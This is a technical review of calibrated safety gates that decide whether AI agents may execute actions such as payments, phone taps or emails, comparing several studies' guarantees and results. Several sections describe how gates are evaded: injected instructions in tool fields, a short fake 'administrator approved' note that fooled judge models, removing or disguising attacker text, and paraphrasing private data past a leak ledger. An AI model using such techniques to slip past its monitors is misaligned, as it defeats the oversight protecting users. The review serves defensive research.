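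Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They wanted prediction intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals did so 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Using the correct weights raised this to 90.8%, though results varied more from split to split. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

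A firm would have to estimate its weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This needs no harm labels, but errors in the weights affect the threshold, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. Aldirawi and colleagues, who study losses that are not monotone, also leave the finite-sample case with estimated weights open. One term in their bound for known weights depends on the number of cases divided by the square of the largest weight, so if that weight triples, the firm needs nine times as many cases to keep the term unchanged. When the agent's own policy causes the shift, the firm may be able to compute the weights from the old and new policies' action probabilities.

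When nobody can describe a change in advance, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) uses weights fixed beforehand, such as lower weights for older cases. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from missed answers to any bounded monotone loss. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the imaginary harmful case has weight 1. Expected loss is then at most α plus a weighted average of distances, one for each past case. The distance for past case i measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when case i and the new case are swapped. If the cases are independent, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

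In a simulated series of 2,000 points, Farinhas and colleagues gave each past point 0.99 times the weight of the next one. They set a budget of 20% for the share of correct labels missed. When the data changed abruptly twice, the standard rule missed 24.6% on average and the weighted rule missed 19.6%. Under gradual drift, the averages were 22.5% and 18.2%. Even so, the theorem guarantees only a bound of 20% plus the unknown distance term.

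The smaller budgets that people want for agents make this much harder. With a factor of 0.99, the weights of all past cases add up to less than 99, however long the history. The imaginary harmful case therefore always makes up more than 1% of the total, so a gate with a 1% budget must withhold everything. A factor of 0.999 lowers the smallest possible budget to about 0.1%, but raises the average age of the weighted evidence to about 1,000 cases. The distance term then stays below one percentage point only if the distribution moves by at most half a percentage point per 1,000 payments.

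*ToolChain-CRC* weights past runs by their similarity to current ones. Its guarantee under drift assumes that the rate of harm changes by at most a constant times the distance between the runs' descriptions. Opoku and Banahene estimated that constant on a simulated stream with a target of 8%. After the shift, measured harm was 0.3%, but the median estimated margin was 67.5 percentage points. They offer the margin as a warning signal and state that no method can certify the same risk level after drift without an assumption connecting old data to new.

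### How much a gate has to withhold

Even with a perfect match between past and future, a gate cannot meet a strict budget without withholding something. Kotte calculates the minimum for the harm rate among executed actions. Let μ be the average loss if the gate executed everything, M the largest possible loss, and p the share of actions it executes. Executed actions contribute at most αp to μ, because their average loss must not exceed α. Withheld ones contribute at most M(1 − p), because none can have a loss above M. Together,

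μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

and solving for the share withheld gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

If 3% of proposed payments are harmful, the target is 1% and M is 1, the minimum abstention rate is 0.02/0.99, or about 2.02%. Out of 1,000 payments, 30 are harmful. Withholding 20 of them leaves 10 harmful payments among the remaining 980, which is just over 1%, so the gate has to withhold 21.

The minimum abstention is slightly lower for the executed-harm rate. If that rate is at most α, withheld actions must account for at least μ − α of the total loss. They can account for at most M(1 − p), so the gate must withhold at least (μ − α)/M of all actions. This comes to 2%, or 20 payments in 1,000.

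A gate reaches these floors only if every payment it withholds is harmful. Suppose the scorer catches 20 of the 30 harmful payments but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. The executed-harm rate is then 1%, but the gate withholds 117 payments. If the scores are noise, the gate has to withhold two thirds of all payments to meet the same budget. The harm rate among executed payments would then stay at 3% at every threshold, so no threshold could bring it down to 1%.

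Kotte audited the floor on 159 combinations of model, dataset and target in which the base error rate exceeded the target. None of the 35 certified gates withheld less than the floor, and neither did an ideal gate given the right answers. This mainly confirms that the calculations are right, since the algebra also holds for each test sample that meets its target. The audit is more informative about 1 − α/μ, a formula that could be mistaken for the floor. It gives the share to withhold when scores are noise, and the ideal gate withheld less than that in 156 of the 159 cases.

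The abstention floor depends on the agent and the task, so reducing the error rate μ will lower it, but adding calibration data will not. Kotte reports error rates of 42% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 24% for one with 72 billion on extracting names from news text. With a 10% error target, the floor falls from 35.6% for the smaller model to 15.6% for the larger one.

Distribution shifts also change the minimum abstention rate, because μ is the harm rate in deployment. If an attack raises the share of harmful payments from 3% to 10%, the minimum share the gate must withhold to meet its executed-harm target rises from 2% to 9%. A gate that still withholds only 5% of payments must then execute harmful payments in at least 5% of proposals, regardless of its calibration data. Kotte notes that reweighting cannot avoid this. A firm can easily check whether its gate withholds enough by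 estimating μ from a random sample of recent proposals, including withheld ones, and comparing it with the share the gate withholds.

### What an average means for one payment or one user

Suppose a gate executes ten harmful payments out of 1,000 proposals, which is within a 1% budget. If all ten came from a branch office that made 20 proposals, half of that office's proposals led to harm. The guarantee allows this because it averages over all proposals.

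Ideally, a gate would keep expected harm below 1% for every possible input. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), conclude that the equivalent guarantee for prediction sets is impossible "in any meaningful sense" without further assumptions. A similar argument applies to gates. Suppose that inputs vary so finely that none ever repeats exactly, and that the distribution is changed so that every action in a tiny neighbourhood of one input is certain to do harm. If the neighbourhood is small enough, 999 calibration cases will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the gate behaves as it did before the change. To meet the guarantee, it may execute an action there with a probability of at most 1%. The same holds at every other input, so a gate with this guarantee would have to withhold nearly every action.

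A firm can get a separate guarantee for each branch office or type of action by calibrating on each group separately, but with a 1% budget every group needs at least 99 labelled cases of its own. Fifty groups therefore need at least 4,950. Rahman and colleagues pool the kinds of field that they cannot certify individually into one high-risk group, which saves data but gives up the separate guarantees.

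Groups are harder to handle when the decision defines them. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, give the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average over all patients but unsafe for those it sends to surgery. Their method uses a conformal set to list the diagnoses that remain plausible for a patient. The decision-maker picks the treatment with the best worst-case outcome over that set, and that outcome is the promised minimum. They want at most a share α of outcomes to fall below the promised minimum among the patients given each treatment.

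Ordinary calibration by group does not achieve this, because changing the sets changes who gets which treatment, and so changes the groups. Zhu and colleagues account for this feedback when calibrating a threshold for each action, and they prove a finite-sample guarantee. On two real datasets, their method had lower error rates for individual actions than ordinary conformal methods, and its decisions were about as useful. One drawback is that it can fall back on a safe default in borderline cases where a specialised action would have been better.

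The theory covers a finite list of actions and still requires exchangeable cases. An agent's tools form such a list, but the payees, amounts and message texts it can fill in do not. A firm could use this approach to limit bad outcomes across its payments as a class, but not to limit the risk of a single $88,000 transfer to an unfamiliar account.

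## Tests on recorded runs: single actions and tool-call arguments

The easiest way to test a gate is to run it on labelled proposals from a log and count the harmful ones it lets through. Researchers have done this for units as small as one tap on a phone or one argument of a tool call, such as the payee. The gates mostly stayed within their harm budgets, but this is weaker evidence for calibration than it sounds, because in some tests executing every action would also have met the budget, and in others the gate met it by blocking a large share of harmless work.

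### A gate for taps and keystrokes

CORA, the gate that Feng and colleagues built for phone agents, consists of two trained models and a calibrated threshold. The scorer, called the Guardian, is a version of AutoGLM-Phone-9B, a model made for operating Android phones, with an added layer that outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,588 labelled steps, about half of them harmful, although harmful steps are rare in ordinary use. Because the Guardian's input includes the proposed action as well as the screen, it can score a tap on "Cancel" differently from a tap on "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen. In a method called Goal-Lock, it also receives the user's original request separately, with an instruction to treat all text on the screen as evidence and never as a new request.

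When a score exceeds the threshold, the step goes to the Diagnostician, a second model fine-tuned on 502 examples. It writes a short explanation and classifies the danger as misuse by the user, an injected instruction or the agent's own mistake. It then chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider. The whole arrangement raises the average time per step from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds.

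Feng and colleagues tested the parts separately on 1,075 steps with a 5% budget. Calibration chose a threshold of 0.952. The gate then executed 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed. Without Goal-Lock, the scores were less informative. Calibration made up for this, as intended, with a much lower threshold of 0.378, and the share of steps that were both harmful and executed was 4.19%. But with Goal-Lock on, hand-picked thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 also stayed within the budget, with this share below 2%, so calibration mainly let the gate execute slightly more steps. Feng and colleagues also describe the 1,075 steps as both a calibration pool and a holdout. If they used the same steps to set the threshold and measure the harm, the calibration rule itself ensures that harm stays within 5%, so the result doesn't test the method.

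The system exceeded its budget once the Diagnostician handled the rejected steps. At the same threshold, executed harm rose to 5.67%, apparently because some rejected steps still ran. Out of 1,075 steps, the percentages correspond to 967 that ran with the Guardian alone, 26 of them harmful, and 1,003 that ran with both models, 61 of them harmful. If the two experiments used the same steps, 35 of the 36 additional steps that ran were harmful.

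The proof covers only a gate that executes nothing above its threshold. To cover the whole system, Feng and colleagues would have had to calibrate on the final decision, after the Diagnostician has run. This would probably have given a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, since the combined system stayed within 5% at hand-picked thresholds up to 0.8.

### The results on Phone-Harm

The main test of CORA uses Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks. The harmful tasks span 29 apps and are split evenly among misuse, injection and agent mistakes. In one task, the user asks the agent to let anyone edit a document called "password" and to send out the link. In another, the agent reaches an app store's one-tap purchase button.

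On the harmful tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%, against 3.58% for AutoGLM without a gate. CORA's "goal achievement" was 79.80%, against 44.44% for AutoGLM. Its "over-intervention" was 19.23% on the harmful tasks and 0.42% on the benign ones. The meaning of these numbers depends on definitions in the paper's appendix, which don't always fit the results.

The appendix defines the harm rate as the executed-harm rate, which is the quantity the budget limits. AutoGLM was therefore within a 5% budget with no gate, and CORA, which has a gate, did slightly worse at 4.37%. CORA's result is therefore no evidence that calibration reduced harm. Of the steps CORA executed, 5.34% were harmful, so the claim that the budget limits harm among "autonomous actions" would be false here, even though the bound on all proposals held.

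The comparison between systems is also doubtful. On a fixed set of proposals, a gate that only blocks actions cannot increase harm. Yet Feng and colleagues report a harm rate of 24.37% for a keyword filter that blocked some of AutoGLM's proposals and executed the rest, nearly seven times the 3.58% for AutoGLM without a filter. The systems must have faced different steps, or harm was counted differently. The rates for AutoGLM and the filter match 10 and 68 harmful steps out of 279, but CORA's 4.37% does not match any whole number out of 279. If AutoGLM's rate rests on ten harmful steps, the difference between its rate and CORA's is weak evidence that either is safer.

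Goal achievement is harder to interpret. The appendix defines it as the share of steps executed, but by that definition an agent without a gate would score 100%, not 44.44%. The main text describes it as "task-level intervention correctness", and the two percentages equal 79/99 and 44/99, which suggests a count of tasks. CORA therefore probably responded appropriately to harmful tasks more often than AutoGLM did, which is useful but doesn't mean that users got more done. A separate test used 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that checks whether the phone ends up in the requested state. CORA completed eight and AutoGLM alone completed six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

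The appendix counts every call to the Diagnostician as over-intervention, whether justified or not, so the rate on harmful tasks mixes needless interruptions with correct ones. The 0.42% rate on benign tasks includes only false alarms and is impressively low, but CORA did not match it on MobileRisk, another team's benchmark. There it caught 76.47% of the unsafe cases and raised a false alarm on 53.92% of the safe ones.

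Even small false-alarm rates add up over a run. Abrich (2026) calculates in *Screenshots Are Not State* that a checker with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would wrongly interrupt 72.3% of 25-step runs. At 0.42% per step, the same formula gives about 10%.

The theorem would not have applied to Phone-Harm even if the measurements had been flawless. People wrote the benchmark's tasks independently of the automatically collected runs used for training and calibration, and Feng and colleagues call it an external test distribution. This is a sensible way to look for failures on unfamiliar cases, but it means the calibration and test steps are not exchangeable. Whether the result is above or below 5% therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theorem.

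The harm labels are also uncertain. A language model, Qwen-3, judged the steps, and for two of the three harm types it was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient. Feng and colleagues report high agreement with human annotators but give no figure. The reported rate excludes any harm that the judge missed.

### How a safe average can hide a dangerous field

A harm budget can be so loose that the gate doesn't need to block anything, as 5% was for AutoGLM. Rahman and colleagues found the same problem within individual tool calls. A payment call contains several arguments, or fields, and a thief needs to change only the account number. If the gate averages violations over all fields, the many harmless ones can keep the average low even when the account number has been changed.

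The proposed remedy, role-stratified conformal risk control, gives each field a role. A "target" is a recipient or account, a "credential" is something like a password, and "content" is material such as an email body. A field is violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent. The ordinary calibration rule then sets a separate threshold for each role, using only past fields with that role.

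The size of the dilution follows from simple algebra. Let p be the share of fields with a given role, V the rate of violated and allowed fields within that role, and α the budget for all fields together. The role contributes pV to the overall rate. Other roles contribute zero or more, so pV cannot exceed α, and therefore

V ≤ α / p.

About 12% of the fields in recorded runs of AgentDojo's office tasks were targets, meaning recipients and accounts. A 1% overall budget allows ten violations in 1,000 fields, and all ten can fall among the roughly 120 targets, which would give the targets a violation rate of about 8%.

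A firm could shrink the overall budget to 0.12%, which would hold targets to 1%. But the gate would then apply the same strict limit to email bodies, which often have good reason to draw on outside text. Rahman and colleagues prove that a controller given only overall scores and losses cannot avoid this. They construct two cases with identical scores and identical overall harm, where all violations affect targets in one case and content in the other. The controller can't distinguish the cases, so it has to apply the limit that protects targets in both. The smaller budget doesn't save data either. It requires at least 833 calibration fields, of which about 100 would be targets, while separate calibration at 1% needs 99 targets.

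Rahman and colleagues measured the effect by replaying recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. On a single split of the AgentDojo data with GPT-4o, a gate with a 10% overall budget let through violations in 10.5% of target fields. Over 20 splits with the same budget, the average was 5.0% for GPT-4o and between 1.1% and 5.0% across the six models. With separate thresholds and a 1% budget for targets, the average never exceeded 0.3%. Part of this improvement comes from the stricter budget, not from separating the roles.

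The result on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, is starker, though it covers only GPT-4o-mini. With a 10% overall budget, the gate let through every attacked target field, yet violations made up only 2.9% of all fields. The rule could therefore meet the budget without blocking any of the attacks. With a separate threshold for target fields, their violation rate was 0%.

Even with a separate threshold for each role, a low error rate on the many fields that aren't attacked can hide failures on the few that are. In the AgentDojo recordings, between 85% and 94% of target fields were under attack, depending on the model. An office would see far fewer attacks. If one account field in 100 is attacked, a gate can let every attack succeed and still meet a 1% budget for accounts.

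Calibrating only on attacked fields bounds the share of attacks that get through, however rare attacks are, if future attacks resemble past ones. This is probably the better target for a firm worried about theft, but it requires labelled attacks, which are scarce.

*What Can Be Enforced?* calibrated 23 judge models on written instructions from AgentDojo, 97 harmless and 35 malicious, with a limit on the share of malicious instructions that the gate may miss. Each split left only 17 or 18 malicious instructions for calibration, too few for the rule to certify a 5% limit, so all 23 gates blocked everything at that limit. At a 10% limit, a gate using a Gemma model missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The judges saw only the instructions, without the emails or earlier steps that would help to tell an attack from a request, so a judge with more context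 might do better.

### The cost of protecting one kind of field

With a 1% budget for targets, and with any call containing a flagged field rejected, the role-specific gate left task success in the replay at between 9.4% and 14.9%, depending on the model, compared with an average of 35.1% without a gate. Rahman and colleagues also tried four ways of setting one threshold for all fields. Task success was often higher with these methods, but the violation rate among targets reached 21.2% in the worst case, and one method reduced task success to 0.4% for one model.

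The range of 9.4% to 14.9% comes from a diagnostic score that no firm could use. The score measures how much a field overlaps with the attacker's intended text, which also determines whether the field counts as violated. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper limit on scorer quality.

The deployable score needs no knowledge of the attack. It is a field's similarity to the untrusted material the agent has read minus its similarity to the user's request. For target fields, it reaches 0.71 on the ranking scale where 0.5 is chance, and the diagnostic score reaches 0.93.

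Despite this gap, the two scores performed about equally with a 2% budget. With the deployable score, average target violations were zero for five models and 0.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the gate blocked or changed between 8.4% and 26.1% of harmless fields. With the diagnostic score, it blocked or changed between 8.8% and 25.0%. A score's overall ranking quality is evidently a poor guide to how many harmless fields the gate will block or change. Under a strict budget, that number depends on how many violated fields have low scores, which can differ greatly between two scores with the same overall ranking quality.

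How much the deployable score reduces task success is less certain. In the paper's summary table for this score, average task success is 9.9% when the gate rejects flagged calls and 25.2% when it restores the trusted value of a flagged field. Another table has the same averages but is labeled as results of the diagnostic score, so at least one label seems to be wrong.

A simpler gate, modelled on a system called PACT, used one fixed threshold for all arguments. It was almost as safe and completed more tasks. In the summary table, attacks succeeded in 2.1% of attacked runs with this gate, in none with role-specific calibration and in 39.7% with no defence. Task success was 27.2% with rejection and 32.3% with restored values. Reducing attack success from 2.1% to zero lowered task success by 17 percentage points under rejection, but by only seven when the gate restored trusted values. A firm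 that keeps a reliable supplier register can therefore protect account numbers with a much smaller loss of task success than one that can only refuse the payment.

Some of the lost work may be avoidable. Calibration used between 145 and 531 target fields per model. With 531 independent fields, well-spread scores and frequent attacks, a rule with a 2% budget should have an expected violation rate of at least about 1.6%. The measured average violation rates were close to zero, so the gate left most of its budget unused. Tied scores are a likely reason, since many attacked fields may get the same score when the agent copies the attacker's text word for word.

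Credentials were too rare to certify separately. Each split had 0 to 22 credentials for calibration, and the smallest certifiable budget averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Pooling credentials with targets and commands allowed a 1% budget to be certified, and Rahman and colleagues observed no credential violations. But if credentials make up 5% of the pooled group, a 1% budget for the group permits violations in up to 20% of credentials.

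When a run contains several fields with the same role, the main results count each field as a separate case. Each run has at most one attacked field per role, so the extra fields are all harmless. They enlarge the calibration set, which permits a looser threshold, but they add no attacks. Counting each run as one case avoids this.

### Attacks that the calibration data do not contain

An attacker who knows about the gate will try to lower the risk score. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested a very simple way to do this, a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the note raised the miss rate on malicious instructions by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. The Gemma judge's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%.

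The paper also proves that, under attack, the expected miss rate for a single action is at most the calibrated limit plus η, the largest increase that the attacker can cause at any threshold. The Gemma result suggests that η is at least about 57 percentage points for that judge, so a 10% limit would become a bound no better than 67%. A firm that knew η could recover the guarantee by calibrating to a lower limit, as long as η was smaller than the limit it wanted. But the guarantee needs an upper bound on η, and trying out attacks can only give a lower bound. For an agent that takes many steps, the bound adds η once for every step.

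Rahman and colleagues tested their gate against several kinds of change, and they distinguish measured compliance from certification. The results below are for target fields with a 2% budget. "Frozen" thresholds come from the old data, and "recalibrated" ones use labelled cases from the new conditions.

| Change | Thresholds | Measured violation rate | Does a guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight transfers to other models and attacks | Frozen | 0% in all eight | No |
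| Tool suite absent from calibration, 24 combinations with models | Frozen | At most 1.5% | No |
| Least detectable injection from new attack families | Frozen | 0.0% | No |
| Attacker's exact text absent from readable content | Recalibrated | At most 0.06% | Yes, if later attacks are exchangeable with these |
| Scores growing noisier over nine stages | Recalibrated at each stage | 0.1% to 0.5% | Yes, at each stage, under exchangeability |

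Where a guarantee applies, it covers an average rate of 2%, not the lower rates measured. The frozen thresholds succeeded without a guarantee, but the gate blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields in the shifted conditions and 42.2% on unseen tool suites. A gate this strict leaves a wide margin, so a moderate change is less likely to push it over budget.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the results in the eight transfers came from separating the roles or from conformal calibration. Fixed role-specific thresholds without the conformal correction also met the budget in all eight. A conformal threshold shared by all roles met it in only 57.5% of conditions on average. The robustness in this test therefore came from separating the roles. When both methods could recalibrate on the changed data, the conformal correction raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%. On unseen tool suites without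 recalibration, all 24 combinations stayed within budget with the correction, compared with 19 for fixed role-specific thresholds.

The general bound for shifted data, which adds the total variation distance to the budget, was little help in predicting these results. In the noise experiments, the fixed role-specific threshold first exceeded 2% at a distance of about 0.41, where the bound allowed 43%. Wrong role labels did more damage. When Rahman and colleagues mislabelled 10% of roles at random, target violations rose to 1.9%, and at 30% they reached 4.5%. Somebody therefore has to check that a new tool's "destination" argument gets the same role as an old tool's "recipient".

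The test that removed the attacker's exact text gave the most worrying results. The scores depend heavily on finding text in the field that also appears in the untrusted material. Without the exact text, the ranking quality of an overlap-based score fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than chance. With the PACT-style threshold set on the original attacks and left unchanged, the share of target fields that were violated and allowed rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case.

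Recalibration brought the role-specific gate back within budget, but the gate then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields with this weakened score, and still 77% with the standard deployable score. When the attacker had disguised the text instead of removing it, a score based on short runs of characters reduced the share to 64%. The guarantee holds under such attacks only because a gate can always meet its budget by refusing nearly everything.

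The attacker in these tests is also weaker than a real one. In the adaptive test, the attacker chooses the least detectable of several successful prompts but doesn't keep rewriting a prompt in response to the gate's decisions. The attacker can't tamper with the calibration data either. The gate checks only the values of fields, so if hidden text persuades the agent to call a different tool, leave out a required step or do things in the wrong order, every field can pass while the action is still harmful. The replay never runs the agent again after a blocked or corrected call, so it can't show whether the agent would then find another way to do what the attacker wants.

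## Tests on recorded runs: whole episodes

A gate that limits harm to 1% per step can still allow harm in far more than 1% of runs. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of executed harm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. Over 100 steps it is 63.4%. Without independence, the 20-step figure can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how harm clusters. The per-step rate alone does not determine where an agent falls in this range. Lin and colleagues point out that better calibration of single steps does not guarantee calibration over a run.

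One remedy is to divide the run's risk limit, δ, among its steps. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a limit of δ/H on each of H steps keeps the run within δ, provided that harmful proposals in calibration and deployment are exchangeable. For a 20-step run with a 5% limit, each step gets 0.25%, and certifying that takes at least 399 labelled harmful proposals. The paper notes that calibrating on the loss of the whole episode avoids the division. This lowers the minimum to 19 labelled episodes, but somebody has to check each one from beginning to end.

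*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one step in a run fails from the share of runs that the system passes to a human. A firm cannot measure the chance of failure directly in deployment, because it depends on labels that nobody has yet. The firm can count the runs passed to a human, but their share generally differs from the chance of failure.

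### A robot that asks for help

Calibration on whole sequences predates the recent gates for software agents. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. At each step, the model writes several possible next actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps the options whose scores reach a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person for help.

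Because the steps of one task are not exchangeable, Ren and colleagues treat each past task as one case and score it by the lowest confidence the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the user wants 75% of tasks to succeed, they set a threshold that this score reaches in roughly three quarters of past tasks. The score reaches the threshold exactly when the confidence at every step does, so in those tasks the correct option stays on the list throughout. The robot can therefore apply the threshold one step at a time without knowing how the task will continue.

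This argument holds even though the robot's actions affect the situations it faces later. The calibration sequences record the situations that follow correct steps, and a new run departs from these only after a mistake, which already counts as a failure. When the robot asks for help, the run stays correct only if the person picks the right option. The guarantee assumes that they do, and that the robot can physically carry out the plan.

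Ren and colleagues ran 50 trials in which a robot arm sorted toy food. With a target of 75%, the plan was correct in 76% of trials and the task succeeded in 74%. The close match with the target is partly luck, since the standard error with 50 trials is about six percentage points. The robot needed help in 92% of the trials. Without any help, 38% of tasks succeeded.

Others have since used the same idea. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the lowest-score construction in work on robots. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, extend conformal risk control to sequences of outputs from generative models and require only that different sequences be exchangeable. Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *From Debate to Decision*, similarly calibrate the pooled answer of several models that debate a question, instead of calibrating each model. At a 5% error level, their rule caught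 81.9% of the cases in which the models had agreed on a wrong answer.

### Counting all harm up to the stop

Yu and colleagues developed CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget) for agents that send emails and pay invoices. Instead of asking a person to choose the next step, which works for a robot that sorts food, CARB either lets a run continue or stops it for good. It uses a ledger, a list of harmful events defined in advance. The loss of an episode is 1 if any of these events happened before CARB stopped the run, even if the damage was repaired later, and 0 otherwise.

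Calibration replays episodes recorded without a gate. For each candidate threshold, a program goes through an episode until it reaches a proposal that scores too high, discards the rest, and checks the ledger for the part that remains. It then applies the ordinary conformal rule, treating each episode as one case. A higher threshold lets each run go at least as far, and going further cannot remove a harmful event, so the loss is monotone and the standard proof applies. If the calibration episodes and the next one are exchangeable, the probability that the next one does harm before the gate stops it is at most α, however its steps depend on each other.

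In the earlier example of the leaked certificate, someone who labels the read, the note and the email separately may miss the leak. Even if they label the email "harmful", dividing by the length of the run makes the leak look small. An agent that leaked a certificate in every 20-step run would have a harm rate of only 5% per step, but 100% per run.

The scorer also needs the earlier read as input. If it gives the same score to an email that leaks the certificate and to a harmless one, the gate has to treat them alike. If one in ten such emails is a leak and the budget is 1%, the gate can send at most one in ten of the harmless ones.

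G-CARB, an extension of CARB, selects which earlier records the scorer receives. It links records that share an identifier or repeat exact text, and when private data can reach an outgoing action, it passes on only the chain between them. The ledger still covers everything the agent did. The scorer sums fixed weights and uses no language model. An earlier private record in its input adds 0.10 to the score. If the agent is about to send something outside, the scorer adds another 0.52 when a chain connects the private record to that action and 0.16 when none does. Unrelated private records therefore raise the scores of harmless emails, and leaving those records out lowers the scores.

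### The price of staying within budget

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, using 984 ungated episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They randomly split each set into calibration and test halves 200 times and averaged the results. For comparison, they calibrated a gate on the share of executed steps that were harmful.

The table gives the results for two budgets. The last three columns come from a version of episode calibration in which the scorer is given randomly selected earlier records, as many as in G-CARB.

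| Model and budget | Episodes with harm, no gate | Episodes with harm, step-rate calibration | Episodes with harm, episode calibration | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

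With step-rate calibration, harm per step never exceeded 4.4%, which is within both budgets. Yet at three of the four settings, as many episodes contained harm as with no gate at all. Yu and colleagues caution that the comparison changes two things at once, because the step-rate gate used only the current proposal. But the scorer is unlikely to explain the three matches, since the ungated runs already met the budget per step and the rule did not need to stop anything. The two rates also imply that harmful episodes typically had only about five executed actions. In longer runs, a per-step rate would obscure even more of the harm per episode.

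Episode calibration kept average harm within budget at every setting. The theorem guarantees this on average for random splits of one log, so the more informative results are how many episodes the gate stopped and how many tasks were still completed. With a 5% budget, any gate has to stop at least 8.3% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 17.5% of Qwen3's, because ungated harm exceeds the budget by that much. The calibrated gate stopped about half of Qwen2.5's episodes and nearly all of Qwen3's. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 16.8% with this one, and some of the completed tasks may have included harm.

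G-CARB completed more tasks than a gate whose scorer saw the full history, by 10.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5 with a 5% budget and 8.1 points for Qwen3 with a 10% budget. It also used at most about half as many records. But selecting records at random did about as well as selecting them with the graph, so the gain on these logs came from showing the scorer less. This is understandable, since the weights penalise unrelated records.

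The graph had a clear advantage only in runs that the researchers built to test it. One set contained 80 leaks and 240 harmless runs that resembled them, such as a private read followed by an unrelated public email. Every gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while the gate with the full history stopped a third and the gate with random records stopped two thirds.

These chains were easy to trace because the data carried an identifier or reappeared word for word. When Yu and colleagues hid both clues from the gate and kept the old threshold, harm rose back to its level without a gate. An agent that paraphrases a private document could have the same effect. The ledger might also miss such a leak, because it detects private data by an exact marker string.

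### Mistakes behind a good answer

Some agents mainly look things up, call tools and write an answer. *ToolChain-CRC* calibrates on complete runs of such agents because a check on the final answer can miss earlier mistakes. The proof is a short piece of bookkeeping. A released run with a failure either has a visibly wrong answer or has an answer that looks right despite a failure further back. Therefore

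P(released, any failure) = P(released, answer visibly wrong) + P(released, answer looks right, earlier step failed).

A gate calibrated on visible errors limits only the first probability on the right. If that probability is 2%, and another 5% of runs end in a plausible answer based on the wrong document, the total is 7%. Whether the extra 5% matters depends on the use. An answer that happens to be correct may satisfy someone who only needs the answer, but not an auditor who has to rely on the document.

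The method combines the risk scores of the steps, s₁ to s_T, into one score for the run:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T).

Step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give about 0.50. The formula tends to give longer runs higher scores, so twenty steps that each score only 0.05 give 0.64. This does not affect the guarantee, because calibration uses the same formula, but it can make the gate withhold long, harmless runs.

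The loss is zero whenever the system withholds a run. This makes sense for a question-answering system, where a withheld answer misleads nobody, but it would be a mistake for the firm's payment agent, because withholding the confirmation message does not reverse the payment. CARB avoids this problem by counting harm that occurs before the stop.

To handle drift, Opoku and Banahene weight past runs by their similarity to current ones. They also reduce the budget by √(ln(m/δ) / (2n)), where m is the number of candidate thresholds, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and n is the effective number of past runs after weighting.

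The experiments used a budget of 8%, and retrieval or tools became less reliable partway through. The table gives the share of all runs after this shift that the system released despite a failure. The last column covers the whole stream, except in the bottom row, where it covers only runs after the shift.

| Test | Calibrated on final answer | Calibrated on whole run | Whole run, weighted for drift | Runs withheld by the weighted method |
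|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85.2% |
| Retrieval from public passages | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Scripted question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.1% |
| Running agent loop | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86.4% |

In the first four tests, calibrating on the whole run accounted for nearly all of the difference in results, and the weights added little. Opoku and Banahene repeated both simulations with 20 random seeds and found the same pattern. However, the tests favoured the argument. None of them used a language model, and in the scripted question answering, Opoku and Banahene deliberately let unsupported answers look confident.

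The agent loop, which retrieved real passages and used a simple counting tool, was a harder test. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the runs after the shift, and unweighted calibration on whole runs then let through almost three times the budget.

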